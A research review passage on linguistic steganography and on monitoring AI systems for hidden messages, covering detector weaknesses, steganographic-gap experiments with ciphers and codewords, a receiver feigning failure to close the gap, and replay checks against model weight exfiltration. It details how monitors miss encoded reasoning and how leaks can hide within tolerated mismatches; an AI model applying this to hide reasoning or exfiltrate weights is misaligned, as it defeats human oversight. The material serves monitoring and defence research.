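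*A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) reports similar results for three other detectors that use BERT. With 1,000 texts of each kind from Qwen2.5-7B, their error rates were close to 50%. The paper concludes that these findings "strongly validate the security" of its scheme, but a test of this kind cannot support so strong a conclusion.

### A score that can mislead

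Pang and Bai report F1 scores rather than accuracies. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of stegotexts that set off an alarm). A guessing detector's F1, unlike its accuracy, depends on how often it raises an alarm. A detector that raises an alarm at random on 62% of texts has an F1 of 55.3%, equal to the highest score in either paper, and one that always raises an alarm gets 66.7%.

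An F1 score near 50% also doesn't by itself show that detection failed. A detector that catches 35% of stegotexts and raises a false alarm on 5% of covertexts has an F1 of exactly 50%, yet its advantage is 0.3.

All 24 scores in the 2026 paper are above 50%. The detector may have picked up faint traces, or it may have raised alarms slightly more than half the time. The obvious control would be to train the same detector to separate two batches of ordinary text, where there is nothing to find. Both papers include a row for ordinary text in their results but leave its detection score blank.

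Detectors are consistently more accurate against some schemes than others. In the 2026 paper, their accuracy averages 53.4% for the older scheme Meteor, over its two versions and three sender models, compared with 50.3% for the simpler version of Discop. These gaps are hard to interpret, because chance alone would move an accuracy on 400 texts by about 2.5 points, and Pang and Bai report spreads of 2 to 4 points for most scores.

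The highest detection scores in the 2025 paper were for iMEC, a scheme that Yan and Murawaki list as leaving the model's probabilities unchanged. Pang and Bai had rewritten it to run on larger models. On Llama 3, where the detector scored 55.2%, their version recovered only 84% of the hidden bits correctly. Its texts also had a larger share of distinct word pairs than ordinary text, perhaps because the wording differed or just because the texts were shorter. The detector may have picked up a fault in the program, which is the kind of problem these tests are best suited to finding.

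### Schemes that leave traces

To judge a detector, one must know how well it performs when there is a statistical difference to detect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* lists two older schemes, Meteor and ADG, as changing the distribution of the model's text. Researchers usually measure this change by the relative entropy between the model's probabilities and the sender's, averaged over tokens.

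Because relative entropy adds up over a text, this average gives a rough idea of what the best possible monitor could do. Let $D$ be the total in natural-logarithm units. If it comes from many small deviations, the best advantage is about

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{D/2}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Discop* (2023), measured the same schemes as Yan and Murawaki. The table applies the formula to both papers' figures for GPT-2 with its full vocabulary, and to texts of 100 tokens.

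| Scheme | Bits per token (Yan and Murawaki) | Best advantage | Bits per token (Ding and colleagues) | Best advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meteor, basic version | 0.042 | 0.77 | 0.000001 | 0.005 |
| ADG | 0.00016 | 0.06 | 0.013 | 0.50 |
| Discop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two papers' results differ by a factor of 40,000 for Meteor, and by a factor of 80 in the opposite direction for ADG. The papers used different prompts, but differences that large probably come from the programs. Ding and colleagues attribute Meteor's distortion to the way its code cuts off and rounds probabilities. When they limited GPT-2 to the most likely words that together made up 80% of the probability, the distortion rose to 0.051 bits per token. Meteor can be easy or nearly impossible to detect, depending on the implementation and settings.

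This makes the scores for Meteor in the 2026 paper by Pang and Bai hard to interpret. Suppose their version distorted as much as the one Yan and Murawaki measured on Llama-2-7B, 0.012 bits per token. The best possible monitor would have an advantage of more than 0.9 on an 800-token text, and a detector with an F1 of 53% would be missing nearly all of the detectable signal. If their version instead resembled the one Ding and colleagues measured at full vocabulary, there was almost nothing to detect. Pang and Bai do not report the distortion, so their test can't show whether a low score comes from a good scheme or a poor detector.

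The best possible monitor also has access to the sender's scheme and can compute the probability of every token under both distributions. BERT has to learn the difference from 1,200 examples, without being given any probabilities.

Some traces are large enough to detect without a trained detector. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*, tested a scheme that deletes some of the model's candidate words, and found a relative entropy of up to 6.25. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. When the model chose among its 128 likeliest tokens, deleting words raised the perplexity of English text from 12–13 to 27–29. That is more than one extra bit of surprisal per token, so a simple threshold should work on texts of moderate length. In Chinese, however, perplexity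 fell slightly, from just under 8 to about 7, so a monitor that flagged only high perplexity would miss the Chinese sender.

Researchers compute the zeros in the table from the probabilities that the scheme uses, assuming that its pseudorandom numbers are truly random. The figure would therefore still be zero even if the key were short enough to guess.

### What a failed detection is worth

The proofs imply that every efficient detector should fail, including one with 110 million parameters, but that detector's failure is poor evidence that the proofs apply to a particular program. If a programmer gave a scheme a 20-bit key instead of a 128-bit one by mistake, key search would break it, but a classifier trained on labelled texts would almost certainly still score about 50%.

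The tests do rule out cruder mistakes, such as a program that never picks rare words or one that repeats itself because it reuses random numbers. They are therefore useful as software checks. When a scheme has no security proof, they are among the few kinds of evidence available, so the quality of the detector matters a great deal.

Training was brief. Yan and Murawaki trained each detector in batches of 2,048 texts, with twenty passes through the training set. With 3,000 to 6,000 training texts, this gives 40 to 60 parameter updates, and according to the paper, the whole process took about five minutes. Pang and Bai made three passes through their 1,200 training texts. Detectors trained this briefly could miss patterns that longer training would let them find. It would help to know whether the detectors learned to classify even their own training texts.

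The tests are also too small to rule out a weak signal. With 1,000 test texts, measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a true accuracy of 52.5%, an advantage of only 0.05 on one text, would be hard to tell from guessing. But a monitor that applied the same detector to about 1,080 texts from one sender and counted the alarms would misclassify either kind of sender only 5% of the time. Counting alarms would not help against a scheme that meets the conditions of the proofs.

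Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Relatively-Secure LLM-Based Steganography via Constrained Markov Decision Processes for High-Efficiency Embedding*, argue that perfect security may be unnecessary when the monitor has limited computing power. Their sender hides more bits per token by deviating slightly from the language model's probabilities, with a cap on the total deviation. They work out the best strategies for toy languages with two or three words.

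Huang and colleagues' cap gives later tokens less weight than earlier ones, though a monitor that reads the whole text has no reason to do so. Small deviations also add up. At a total variation distance of 0.01 per token, the upper bound on a monitor's advantage reaches 1 after 100 tokens. Their constraint doesn't include a model of the monitor, so it doesn't show how close a real one would come to that bound.

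### Bigger detectors, more data and the wrong source

Yan and Murawaki tested detectors of different sizes. Averaged over both schemes and all three senders, accuracy was 49.4% for BERT-base, 50.5% for RoBERTa-base and 49.6% for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large has about three times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base but was no more accurate. It is also almost three times the size of GPT-2, so when GPT-2 was the sender, the monitor was larger than the sender and still did no better than chance.

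The theory predicts this for schemes that preserve the model's distribution. Size might well matter for schemes that distort it, but Yan and Murawaki did not test their detectors on any.

The amount of training data varied between papers, from 1,200 texts to several thousand, without any visible effect on the scores. More data can't help against a scheme that leaves no statistical trace, but 1,200 texts is a small sample for detecting other schemes. The bound of Bun and colleagues requires about two thousand texts for a set of a million tests. BERT can express vastly more tests, although its pretraining on language helps it find the plausible ones.

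A detector can also fail because its training texts come from a different source than the texts it has to classify. Researchers who study hidden data in photographs call this *cover-source mismatch*. A detector trained on pictures from one camera may do much worse on pictures from another because it mistakes differences between the cameras for signs of hidden data. Each of the four sets of text experiments trains and tests detectors on text from the same model, so their scores don't measure how well a detector works on text from a model it wasn't trained on.

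They do show how much ordinary text varies. Entropy per token measures how unpredictable a model's next token is on average, and these are figures for text with nothing hidden in it:

| Model | Change of source | Entropy before (bits per token) | Entropy after (bits per token) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | From likeliest words only (80% of the probability) to full vocabulary | 3.80 | 5.87 |
| Mistral | From English questions to Chinese posts | 0.95 | 2.20 |
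| Llama 3 | From English questions to Chinese posts | 0.69 | 1.33 |

The GPT-2 figures are from Ding and colleagues, and the others are from Pang and Bai's 2025 paper. A change of settings or subject shifts the entropy by 0.6 to 2.1 bits per token. These shifts are much larger than the 0.05 bits per token that Meteor adds at its worst, although entropy and relative entropy measure different things. A detector that had learned to associate surprising text with hidden messages would mostly detect the subject. Like a monitor with a biased baseline, it wouldn't improve with more text from the suspect.

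A wrong assumption about settings can be just as harmful. Suppose a monitor assumes that a model picks only its most likely words, when it really uses its full vocabulary. If the excluded words together have a 10% chance of appearing at each step, only about one in 38,000 innocent texts of 100 tokens avoids them all. A monitor that raised an alarm at any excluded word would flag almost everyone. If the model really did exclude those words, the same rule would be an excellent way to catch a sender who forgot to exclude them.

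### Model text or human text

All these experiments compare stegotext with the output of a language model, not with human writing. Ding and colleagues justify this by arguing that generated text is now so common that sharing it arouses no suspicion. Yan and Murawaki set aside the difference between the model and the true channel as a general limit of language models, and focus on the further difference that the scheme introduces.

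Whether this is reasonable depends on who else uses the channel. Consider a detector of machine-written text that catches 90% of it and wrongly flags 5% of human writing. It can't tell stegotext from other text by the same model, but if all innocent users write their own messages, any machine-written text is suspicious, and the detector's advantage against the sender is 0.85. If half of the innocent messages come from the same model, the false alarm rate rises to 47.5% and the advantage falls to about 0.43. If all of them come from the model, the advantage is zero. A scheme's perfect score in the published tests corresponds only to this last case.

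The last case is the usual one for a monitor of AI systems. The monitored text comes from a language model whether or not it contains a hidden message, so a detector of machine-written text is useless, and the monitor needs to know how this particular model writes when it isn't hiding anything. This is easy to find out in the experiments because a separate program does the hiding, and the researchers get their covertexts by switching it off. If a model has learned to hide messages by itself, the hiding can't be switched off this way. An earlier version of the model could provide the comparison, but then every other change since that version would also look like a sign of hidden messages.

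## Experiments with weaker and stronger language models as monitors

Anwar and colleagues give the same text to the receiver and a trusted monitor (their "Sentinel") and measure how much each improves at a task, which avoids the need for clean text. They can also swap monitors to see how much a monitor's size, training and thinking time matter.

### Measuring what a reader gains

The method builds on *usable information*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It counts only the information a particular kind of reader can use, so an encrypted letter contains none for a reader with ordinary computing power and no key.

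Let $X$ be a question, $Y$ its correct answer and $Z$ the suspect text. Let $V$ be the set of procedures the reader is able to run, and let $u$ score each answer. The reader's best average score with the text is

$$U_V(Y\mid X,Z)=\sup_{d\in V}\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(Y,d(X,Z))\bigr],$$

and $U_V(Y\mid X)$ is the best average score without it. The usable information is the difference,

$$I_V=U_V(Y\mid X,Z)-U_V(Y\mid X).$$

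If $u$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $I_V$ is the number of percentage points by which the text raises the reader's accuracy. It can't be negative, because the reader can ignore the text. Unlike Shannon information, it can increase when the text is processed. For example, translating a French letter into English adds no facts, but makes the letter usable to someone who reads only English.

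The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's usable information minus the monitor's:

$$\Delta=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{mon}},\qquad \tilde\Delta=\frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}}=1-\frac{I_{\text{mon}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

The normalised version, $\tilde\Delta$, is the share of the text's value to the receiver that the monitor can't extract. It is 0 if both gain equally and 1 if the monitor gains nothing.

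In the Rot13 experiment, the receiver was the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which was given its own working on grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. It answered 32.1% of the problems correctly without the working and 90.9% with it. The monitor was a second copy of the same model, given the working with about half the words in Rot13. Its accuracy rose from 32.4% to 67.3%. The receiver gained 58.8 points and the monitor 34.9, so the gap is 23.9 points and the normalised gap is 0.41.

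Both readers had to answer immediately, without reasoning of their own. A model allowed to reason first could solve many of these problems unaided, and the text would then help either reader very little.

The older theory is a special case of this one. Suppose the task is to say whether a text is stegotext, and half the texts are. Suppose also that the receiver always knows the answer and the monitor has unlimited computing power. Anwar and colleagues prove that the normalised gap then equals one minus the total variation distance, so better hiding gives a larger gap. The gap is 0.75 for a single reply from the careless yes-or-sure sender and 1 for a perfectly secure scheme.

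### What the measurement needs

The method's basic conditions are that an auditor can replay the reasoning safely and see its effect before the test ends. Model reasoning usually meets them, but the method would miss a receiver that waits until after the test to act on a message.

The auditor also needs a task that has known answers and can't be solved from the unencoded parts of the text. Anwar and colleagues planted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" in half of the GSM8K texts and encoded every word in Rot13, which leaves numerals unchanged. On the maths problems, the monitor still reached 90.0% accuracy by reading the numbers, compared with 90.6% for the receiver. When asked whether a text contained one of the planted remarks, the receiver was right 95.2% of the time and the monitor 50.4%.

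Leaving something out of the test can also make the gap disappear. Suppose a prisoner's hidden message says "left gate" or "right gate", and the prisoners have agreed to reverse it when it rains. If it rains half the time and the auditor's test leaves out the weather, the message doesn't help the receiver choose a gate, so the gap is zero. Once the test includes the weather, the receiver always picks the correct gate. Anwar and colleagues prove a general version of this, and also show that for any finite list of tasks there is a hidden message that produces no gap on any of them. Adding tasks to the list can reduce the number of such messages but can't eliminate them.

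### A small and a large monitor on the same cipher

The Rot13 experiment used three sets of questions: the GSM8K problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics, chemistry and business from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and 400 puzzles that ask which way up a coin lies after several flips. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote five texts for each question. The researchers had it rewrite all numbers as words so that the cipher would cover them too, and then encoded each word with a fixed probability.

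The monitor was either another copy of the same model or Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. These are the gaps in percentage points:

| Words encoded | GSM8K, 14B | GSM8K, 3B | MMLU-Pro, 14B | MMLU-Pro, 3B | Coin flips, 14B | Coin flips, 3B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | −1.0 | −19.1 | 0.3 | −5.3 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 2.7 | −5.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 23.9 | 24.6 | 14.4 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 17.5 |
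| 100% | 59.2 | 58.9 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 48.3 | 40.1 |

The gap is negative when the monitor gains more from the text than the receiver does. The 3B model solved 14.8% of the GSM8K problems on its own and 92.7% when shown plain working, a gain of 77.9 points. The receiver, which started from a higher base, gained 58.8 points.

The small 3B monitor missed light encoding. Its gap on GSM8K stayed below zero until between 25% and 30% of the words were in Rot13. With the larger monitor, the gap turned positive at about 10%. An auditor who used the 3B model and treated any positive gap as suspicious would have passed texts with a quarter of their words in Rot13.

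A better reader may gain less from a text because it can score higher without it. A larger set of procedures never lowers the best score, with or without the text, but the gap depends on the difference between these two scores, which shrinks if the score without the text rises more.

When a fifth of the words were in cipher, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 13.7 points for the 3B model and 3.6 points for the 14B model. If an auditor had plain texts of the same kind for comparison, the smaller model would be more sensitive to this level of encoding. But Anwar and colleagues designed the gap for cases in which nobody has such texts.

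Monitors with similar gaps can also differ greatly in accuracy. With half the words encoded, the 3B and 14B models' gaps on GSM8K were within a point of each other, but with the text, the 14B model answered 67.3% of the problems correctly and the 3B model 49.0%.

When every word was in cipher, neither model gained anything on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro. On the coin flips, the small model got 59.4% correct and the large one got 50.5%.

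### Codewords and time to think

In a second experiment, the monitors were all the same size and differed in what they knew. Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the coin-flip puzzles by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. One version reasoned in plain words. Another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. For the two coded versions, the training penalised the words "heads" and "tails" in the reasoning and the prompt supplied the codebook. Each version then served as receiver and as monitor:

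| Codewords the receiver uses | Codewords the monitor knows | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---:|
| Sun, Moon, East, West | none | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon | none | 0.70 |
| Sun, Moon, East, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |

When receiver and monitor were the same version, the gap was about zero.

In both of the last two rows of the table, the monitor lacks two of the receiver's codewords, but the gap in one row is more than twice as large as in the other. A monitor that knows "Sun" and "Moon" can follow part of the text and may be able to work out the rest from it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to measure a monitor's strength rather than infer it from a count like the number of unknown codewords.

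A monitor should be able to infer this code without being told it. Once it infers that "Sun" and "Moon" stand for the two sides of a coin, only two mappings are possible, and a little reasoning about the puzzle should settle which is right. The monitors in the table could not do this because they had to answer immediately.

The researchers therefore had two ordinary monitors, the 3B and 14B models, reason for longer about the Sun-and-Moon texts. Each time a monitor was about to stop, they added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning until it had used a set number of tokens. The gap shrank as that number increased.

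This improvement alone wouldn't prove that the monitors had worked out the code, since a model with time to think could simply solve the coin puzzle. The researchers told the monitors not to do this, and had another model, GPT-5-mini, check how often the monitors' reasoning stated that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails. This happened more often as the token budget grew, so at least part of the improvement came from decoding, though some may still have come from solving the puzzle.

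Extra computing power can help a trusted monitor when the code is simple enough to work out. None of the codes in these experiments has a long random key, so the results give no reason to think that more reasoning would defeat a keyed scheme.

### When the more capable model was the worse monitor

In a third experiment, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a substitution cipher and tested whether other models could recover a particular detail from the encoded reasoning. They varied the number of training examples and used four OpenAI models as monitors. The second column shows the share of details that the fine-tuned model recovered from its own text, and the others show normalised gaps.

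| Training examples | Receiver's accuracy | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 49% | −0.11 | −0.02 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 81% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 4,000 | 90% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 87% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 6,000 | 24% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 is generally more capable than GPT-4.1, but it had a much larger gap at every stage. Even GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, did better than both GPT-5 models in every row, though only slightly in the last.

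Apart from any habits that GPT-4.1 shares with its fine-tuned version, one reason may be that the GPT-5 models often returned nothing when given the ciphered text, even when the prompt described the job as decoding. Anwar and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models refuse. The calculation counts an empty answer as a failure, so it can't distinguish inability from unwillingness. An auditor could reasonably count an unexplained refusal as a warning, which would make GPT-5 look like a much better monitor.

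The paper reports that the gap grows as the receiver learns the cipher, but the last row doesn't fit this well. After 6,000 examples, the receiver recovered only 24% of the details from its own text, down from 87%. GPT-5 recovered nothing, so its normalised gap reached the maximum of 1.00, but the plain gap fell from 56 points to 24. When the receiver's own gain is small, the normalised gap can be high even if the code hardly works.

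Shared habits can also leave a code with no secrecy, because the monitor can read it without help. In a test with loan applications, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to summarise applications in a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones, without naming their nationality. The correct decision depended only on nationality. The untrained version of the model, acting as monitor, predicted decisions from the summaries as accurately as the trained one, at 88%. The monitor's gain was about twice the receiver's, so the gap was negative.

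### False alarms from weak monitors

A weak monitor can also produce a gap when nobody is hiding anything, as Proposition E.10 in the paper by Anwar and colleagues proves with a small example. Let $Y$ be the result of a fair coin toss, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The published signal is $Z=Y+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. This signal is a noisy report of the coin and contains no code or secret message.

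A competent reader guesses heads whenever $Z$ is above one half and is right about 69% of the time. A monitor so limited that it always guesses heads is right half the time, with or without $Z$, so its usable information is zero. The gap is 19 points, and the normalised gap is 1, which is also its value for a perfect hiding scheme.

The proof that a positive gap means hidden content therefore needs an assumption, which the paper calls matched public capability. The receiver and monitor must do equally well with everything that doesn't depend on the key. If they don't, the measured gap has two parts:

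$$I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{weak}}=(I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{matched}})+(I_{\text{matched}}-I_{\text{weak}}).$$

The first bracket is the gap with a matched monitor, and the second is the effect of using a weaker one. Both can be estimated from the Rot13 data because the 14B monitor is the same model as the receiver. With a fifth of the words encoded, the gap on coin flips was 6.5 points for the 3B monitor. Only 1.1 points came from the cipher and 5.4 from the monitor's weakness, so using the small monitor exaggerated the problem. On GSM8K, the cipher contributed 2.7 points and the monitor's weakness about −8, which hid the cipher's effect completely.

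False alarms of this kind also appear when small models check the honest work of large ones. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave small models increasingly long portions of this reasoning and recorded how often the small models finished the problem correctly. The average over all portions, which they call "transfer utility", measures how much the reasoning helps a weaker reader.

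They then asked monitors with 1 to 7 billion parameters to judge whether a piece of reasoning was correct. On competition maths, the monitors' precision correlated strongly with transfer utility. For a 3.8-billion-parameter monitor, the rank correlation across models was 0.90 when the researchers had planted the errors and 0.87 when the errors were natural. After they controlled for the length of the reasoning, the correlation was still 0.84 for planted errors but fell to 0.48 for natural ones.

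On logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, the share of errors the monitor caught varied by only 0.18 between the models it was checking, while its precision varied by 0.80. Hard-to-follow reasoning mostly made the monitor object to correct work. On graduate-level science questions, transfer utility had no such benefit. Roytburg and colleagues think this is because the monitors lacked facts that clear reasoning could not supply. The study contains no hidden codes, and its correlations rest on about a dozen models, so it doesn't show how much clearer writing would help against a model that was hiding something.

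Anwar and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between the receiver and several monitors of different capability, to distinguish a weak monitor from a sender that is hiding information. If the gap persists with monitors as capable as the receiver, hiding becomes the more likely explanation.

It is hard to decide which monitors are good enough. An auditor who relied only on the two GPT-5 models would have thought the substitution cipher was well hidden, although GPT-4.1 could read most of it. Picking the monitor with the smallest gap isn't safe either, because on GSM8K that would often be the 3B model. A better measure for the whole panel is the best score any monitor reaches with the text minus the best score any monitor reaches without it. On GSM8K with a fifth of the words encoded, this gives a gap of about 2.7 points instead of −5.5.

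### Readers that do less than they could

The definitions use each reader's best possible score, but researchers have only the score they obtained with a particular prompt. If they underestimate the monitor, they see hiding where there is none, and if they underestimate the receiver, they miss hiding that exists.

A further loan experiment shows how large this error can be. Anwar and colleagues taught a model to mark an applicant's nationality by writing headings either all in capitals or all in lower case. Their monitor had learned from 1,500 ordinary summaries and judged about 68% of ordinary applications correctly, close to the 70% achievable from the financial facts. On the coded summaries, its accuracy dropped to 48%, compared with 100% for the receiver, because the unfamiliar style led it to approve applications regardless of the finances. When the researchers told it to rewrite each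 summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose to 65%. This reduced the gap between monitor and receiver from 52 points to 35, so about a third of the original gap came from using the monitor badly.

The same instruction had no effect on a different code, and the gap stayed near 50 points. In this code, summaries for Welsh applicants noted that information was missing, although the application form had never asked for it. The receiver had learned to ignore these notes but the monitor hadn't, so the text misled the monitor as well as withholding information from it.

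A receiver that knew about the test could also fail on purpose, pretending to get little from its own reasoning in order to close the gap. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than deliberately failing an ordinary test. A model that seemed to gain nothing from its own reasoning would look odd, so the receiver has to fail by the right amount, which depends on a monitor it may not be able to identify.

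On the coin flips with half the words encoded, for example, the receiver would have to lower its accuracy from 100% to about 90% to match the 14B monitor. An auditor who then switched to the 3B monitor would still find an 8-point gap. But the auditor might attribute that gap to the smaller model's weakness, so switching monitors helps only if the auditor knows what gap to expect from an honest receiver.

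### Training strong models to stay readable

A monitor weaker than the model it watches may be enough when that model reasons openly. In *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o monitored the unencoded reasoning of a far more capable model during training, looking for cases where that model exploited flaws in its tests. GPT-4o detected these cases effectively, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini also caught a fair number.

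Stronger models don't necessarily write in a way that weaker ones can use. In the study by Roytburg and colleagues, the most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of twelve for transfer utility, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, also highly accurate, ranked first. Overall, accuracy and transfer utility were weakly correlated (−0.39). The ranking hardly depended on which small model did the reading.

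*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) argues that a stronger monitor isn't enough if a model's reasoning leaves out what influenced its decision, and that developers should train models to include more of this information in it.

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) trains a strong model to write readably by having it write solutions jointly with a weaker one. A coin toss decides which model writes each word. Training updates only the strong model, using the joint solutions that end in a correct answer. If the strong model writes something the weak model can't continue, the solution is likely to fail, so training favours text that the weak model can follow. The method doesn't require a definition of readable text in advance.

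One experiment used two variants of Llama-2-7b on GSM8K. The stronger one had learned from the benchmark's solutions, which repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, and it used this notation in 99% of its answers. The weaker one didn't use it. After twenty rounds of tandem training, the stronger model no longer used the notation. Its accuracy had fallen from 39% to 33%, still well above the weaker model's 24%.

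When the researchers trained the strong model the same way but without a partner, it kept the notation in 99% of its answers. Its accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 40% to 34%, which suggests that the simple training method, not the weak partner, caused the loss. A refined method avoided most of this loss. In other runs, the weak model worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, and the strong model switched from English to its partner's language within 50 to 80 rounds.

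These results don't show directly what tandem training would do to a secret code, because the angle brackets and the English were not attempts to hide anything. Tandem training should discourage a code that the strong model needs in order to reach the answer. The weak partner writes about half the words, and since it doesn't know the code, it would keep interrupting the coded reasoning. A strong model that reasons in "Sun" and "Moon" might soon stop doing so.

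The training would not penalize a hidden message that has nothing to do with the answer. If the strong model passed on a secret merely by choosing between equally natural words, its partner could still continue the text without trouble. A judge that rates how easy the text is to follow would not detect the message either. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. They present this as a complement to tests against models that are trying to evade monitoring.

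The weak partner also has to stay fixed. West and colleagues suggest training both models together as an extension, but warn that the pair might then develop a private code.

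## Monitors that see more than the text, or rewrite it

The security proofs assume that the monitor reads the messages and passes them on unchanged. A company that runs its own language model can also record the random numbers used to choose each word, inspect the model's internal activity, or rewrite the text before the receiver sees it. These measures need little computing power, and they can work even when every monitor that only reads the text has an advantage of zero.

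### Replaying the model's random choices

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate program, the sampler, picks one at random. The sampler's random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator that starts from a short number, the seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the choice.

Suppose the woman who says "yes" three times in four and "sure" otherwise chooses each reply by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and saying "yes" if it is below 0.75. If a sender imitates her and hides bits with perfect security, a warden who sees only the replies cannot tell them from hers. A warden who also has the list of random numbers knows what every reply should have been. Replies chosen independently of the list match it only 5/8 of the time, so ten of them include a mismatch with a probability of 99%. Given the list, every reply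 is determined, so the channel has no min-entropy in which to hide bits.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this idea to defend against theft. An attacker who controls the server that runs a model could smuggle out the model's weights (its parameters) inside replies to an accomplice's questions. They propose that a gateway record every prompt, reply and seed, and that a separate verification server check a random selection with a trusted copy of the model. The verification server runs the model over each prompt and reply in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position, and uses the seed to work out which token the sampler should have picked. For short texts, this is about three to five times as fast as generating the replies again.

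The design assumes that the attacker can't predict which replies the verification server will check, and has no other way to send data, such as through the timing of replies. The attacker's server also must not be able to choose its own seeds. Otherwise it could try seeds until an honest reply carried the right bits, and that reply would pass the replay check.

Replays don't match perfectly even when nobody is cheating. Computers round arithmetic results, so the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly affects the total, and that order can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model outputs. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each token was, given the seed and a small amount of numerical noise, and flag tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold. *DiFR* (2025) uses the same kind of score to check whether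 a provider has misconfigured a model.

### The most that can leak

An attacker can still hide bits in the mismatches that the verifier tolerates. If the verifier accepts any of $k$ tokens at a position, the choice among them carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. Suppose one token in 100 has two acceptable values and every other token has one. A million tokens then allow $2^{10{,}000}$ different texts, so they can carry at most 10,000 hidden bits. This limit holds for every code, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

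At 0.01 bits per token, a million tokens can carry 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. Stealing a model with a terabyte of weights would take 800 trillion tokens at that rate, but a 128-bit key would take only 12,800.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. About 2% of tokens had more than one admissible value. If each had two, the limit would double to 20,000 bits. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, so stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. They give the false-alarm rate for this result as under 0.01 in one place and as 0.01% in another. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could do better by choosing prompts that produce more near-ties.

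The limit is much lower if the receiver doesn't know the seed and the sender learns each random number only after committing to the previous token. The receiver then can't tell the 1% of tokens that the sender chose from the 99% that the seed dictated. In a simplified model where every token is one of two equally likely words, the limit falls from 10,000 bits per million tokens to about 72. (The formula that Rinberg and colleagues print for this case gives a far larger number, because it counts every dictated token as an error, although half of them match the sender's choice by chance.)

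### Telling a slow leak from honest errors

A single mismatch is weak evidence, so a monitor has to combine evidence from many responses. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) does this with a running score that starts at 1. A response raises the score if it contains a mismatch wider than some margin, and otherwise lowers it. The monitor sets the size of these changes so that the score doesn't grow on average when the traffic is honest. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 200 on honest traffic is at most 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. The monitor averages seven of these scores, each with a different margin. With another 0.5% allowed for errors in measuring honest traffic, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%.

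An attacker who didn't know the seed always set off this alarm, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could deviate only at near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. The table shows this attacker's results at the highest leak rate tested on each model.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest responses with a mismatch | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 responses |
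|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 0.030 | 0% |

The attacker was hardest to catch on the two models whose honest tokens mismatched most often. If the attacker's responses on Qwen3-30B-A3B were as long as the honest ones, about 280 tokens each, 250 responses carried about 2,100 hidden bits, enough for sixteen 128-bit keys.

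Watching for longer might not expose this attacker. The monitor counts only an excess over an upper estimate of the honest rate, which it bases on 125 honest responses. If 75% of those responses contain a mismatch, the upper estimate is about 86%, and an attacker who stays below it leaves no lasting evidence on that test. A larger sample of honest responses would narrow the margin. The guarantee against false alarms also holds only if the honest traffic stays the same, so a change in the users' prompts or the server's software may require a new sample.

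### When the code is in the model

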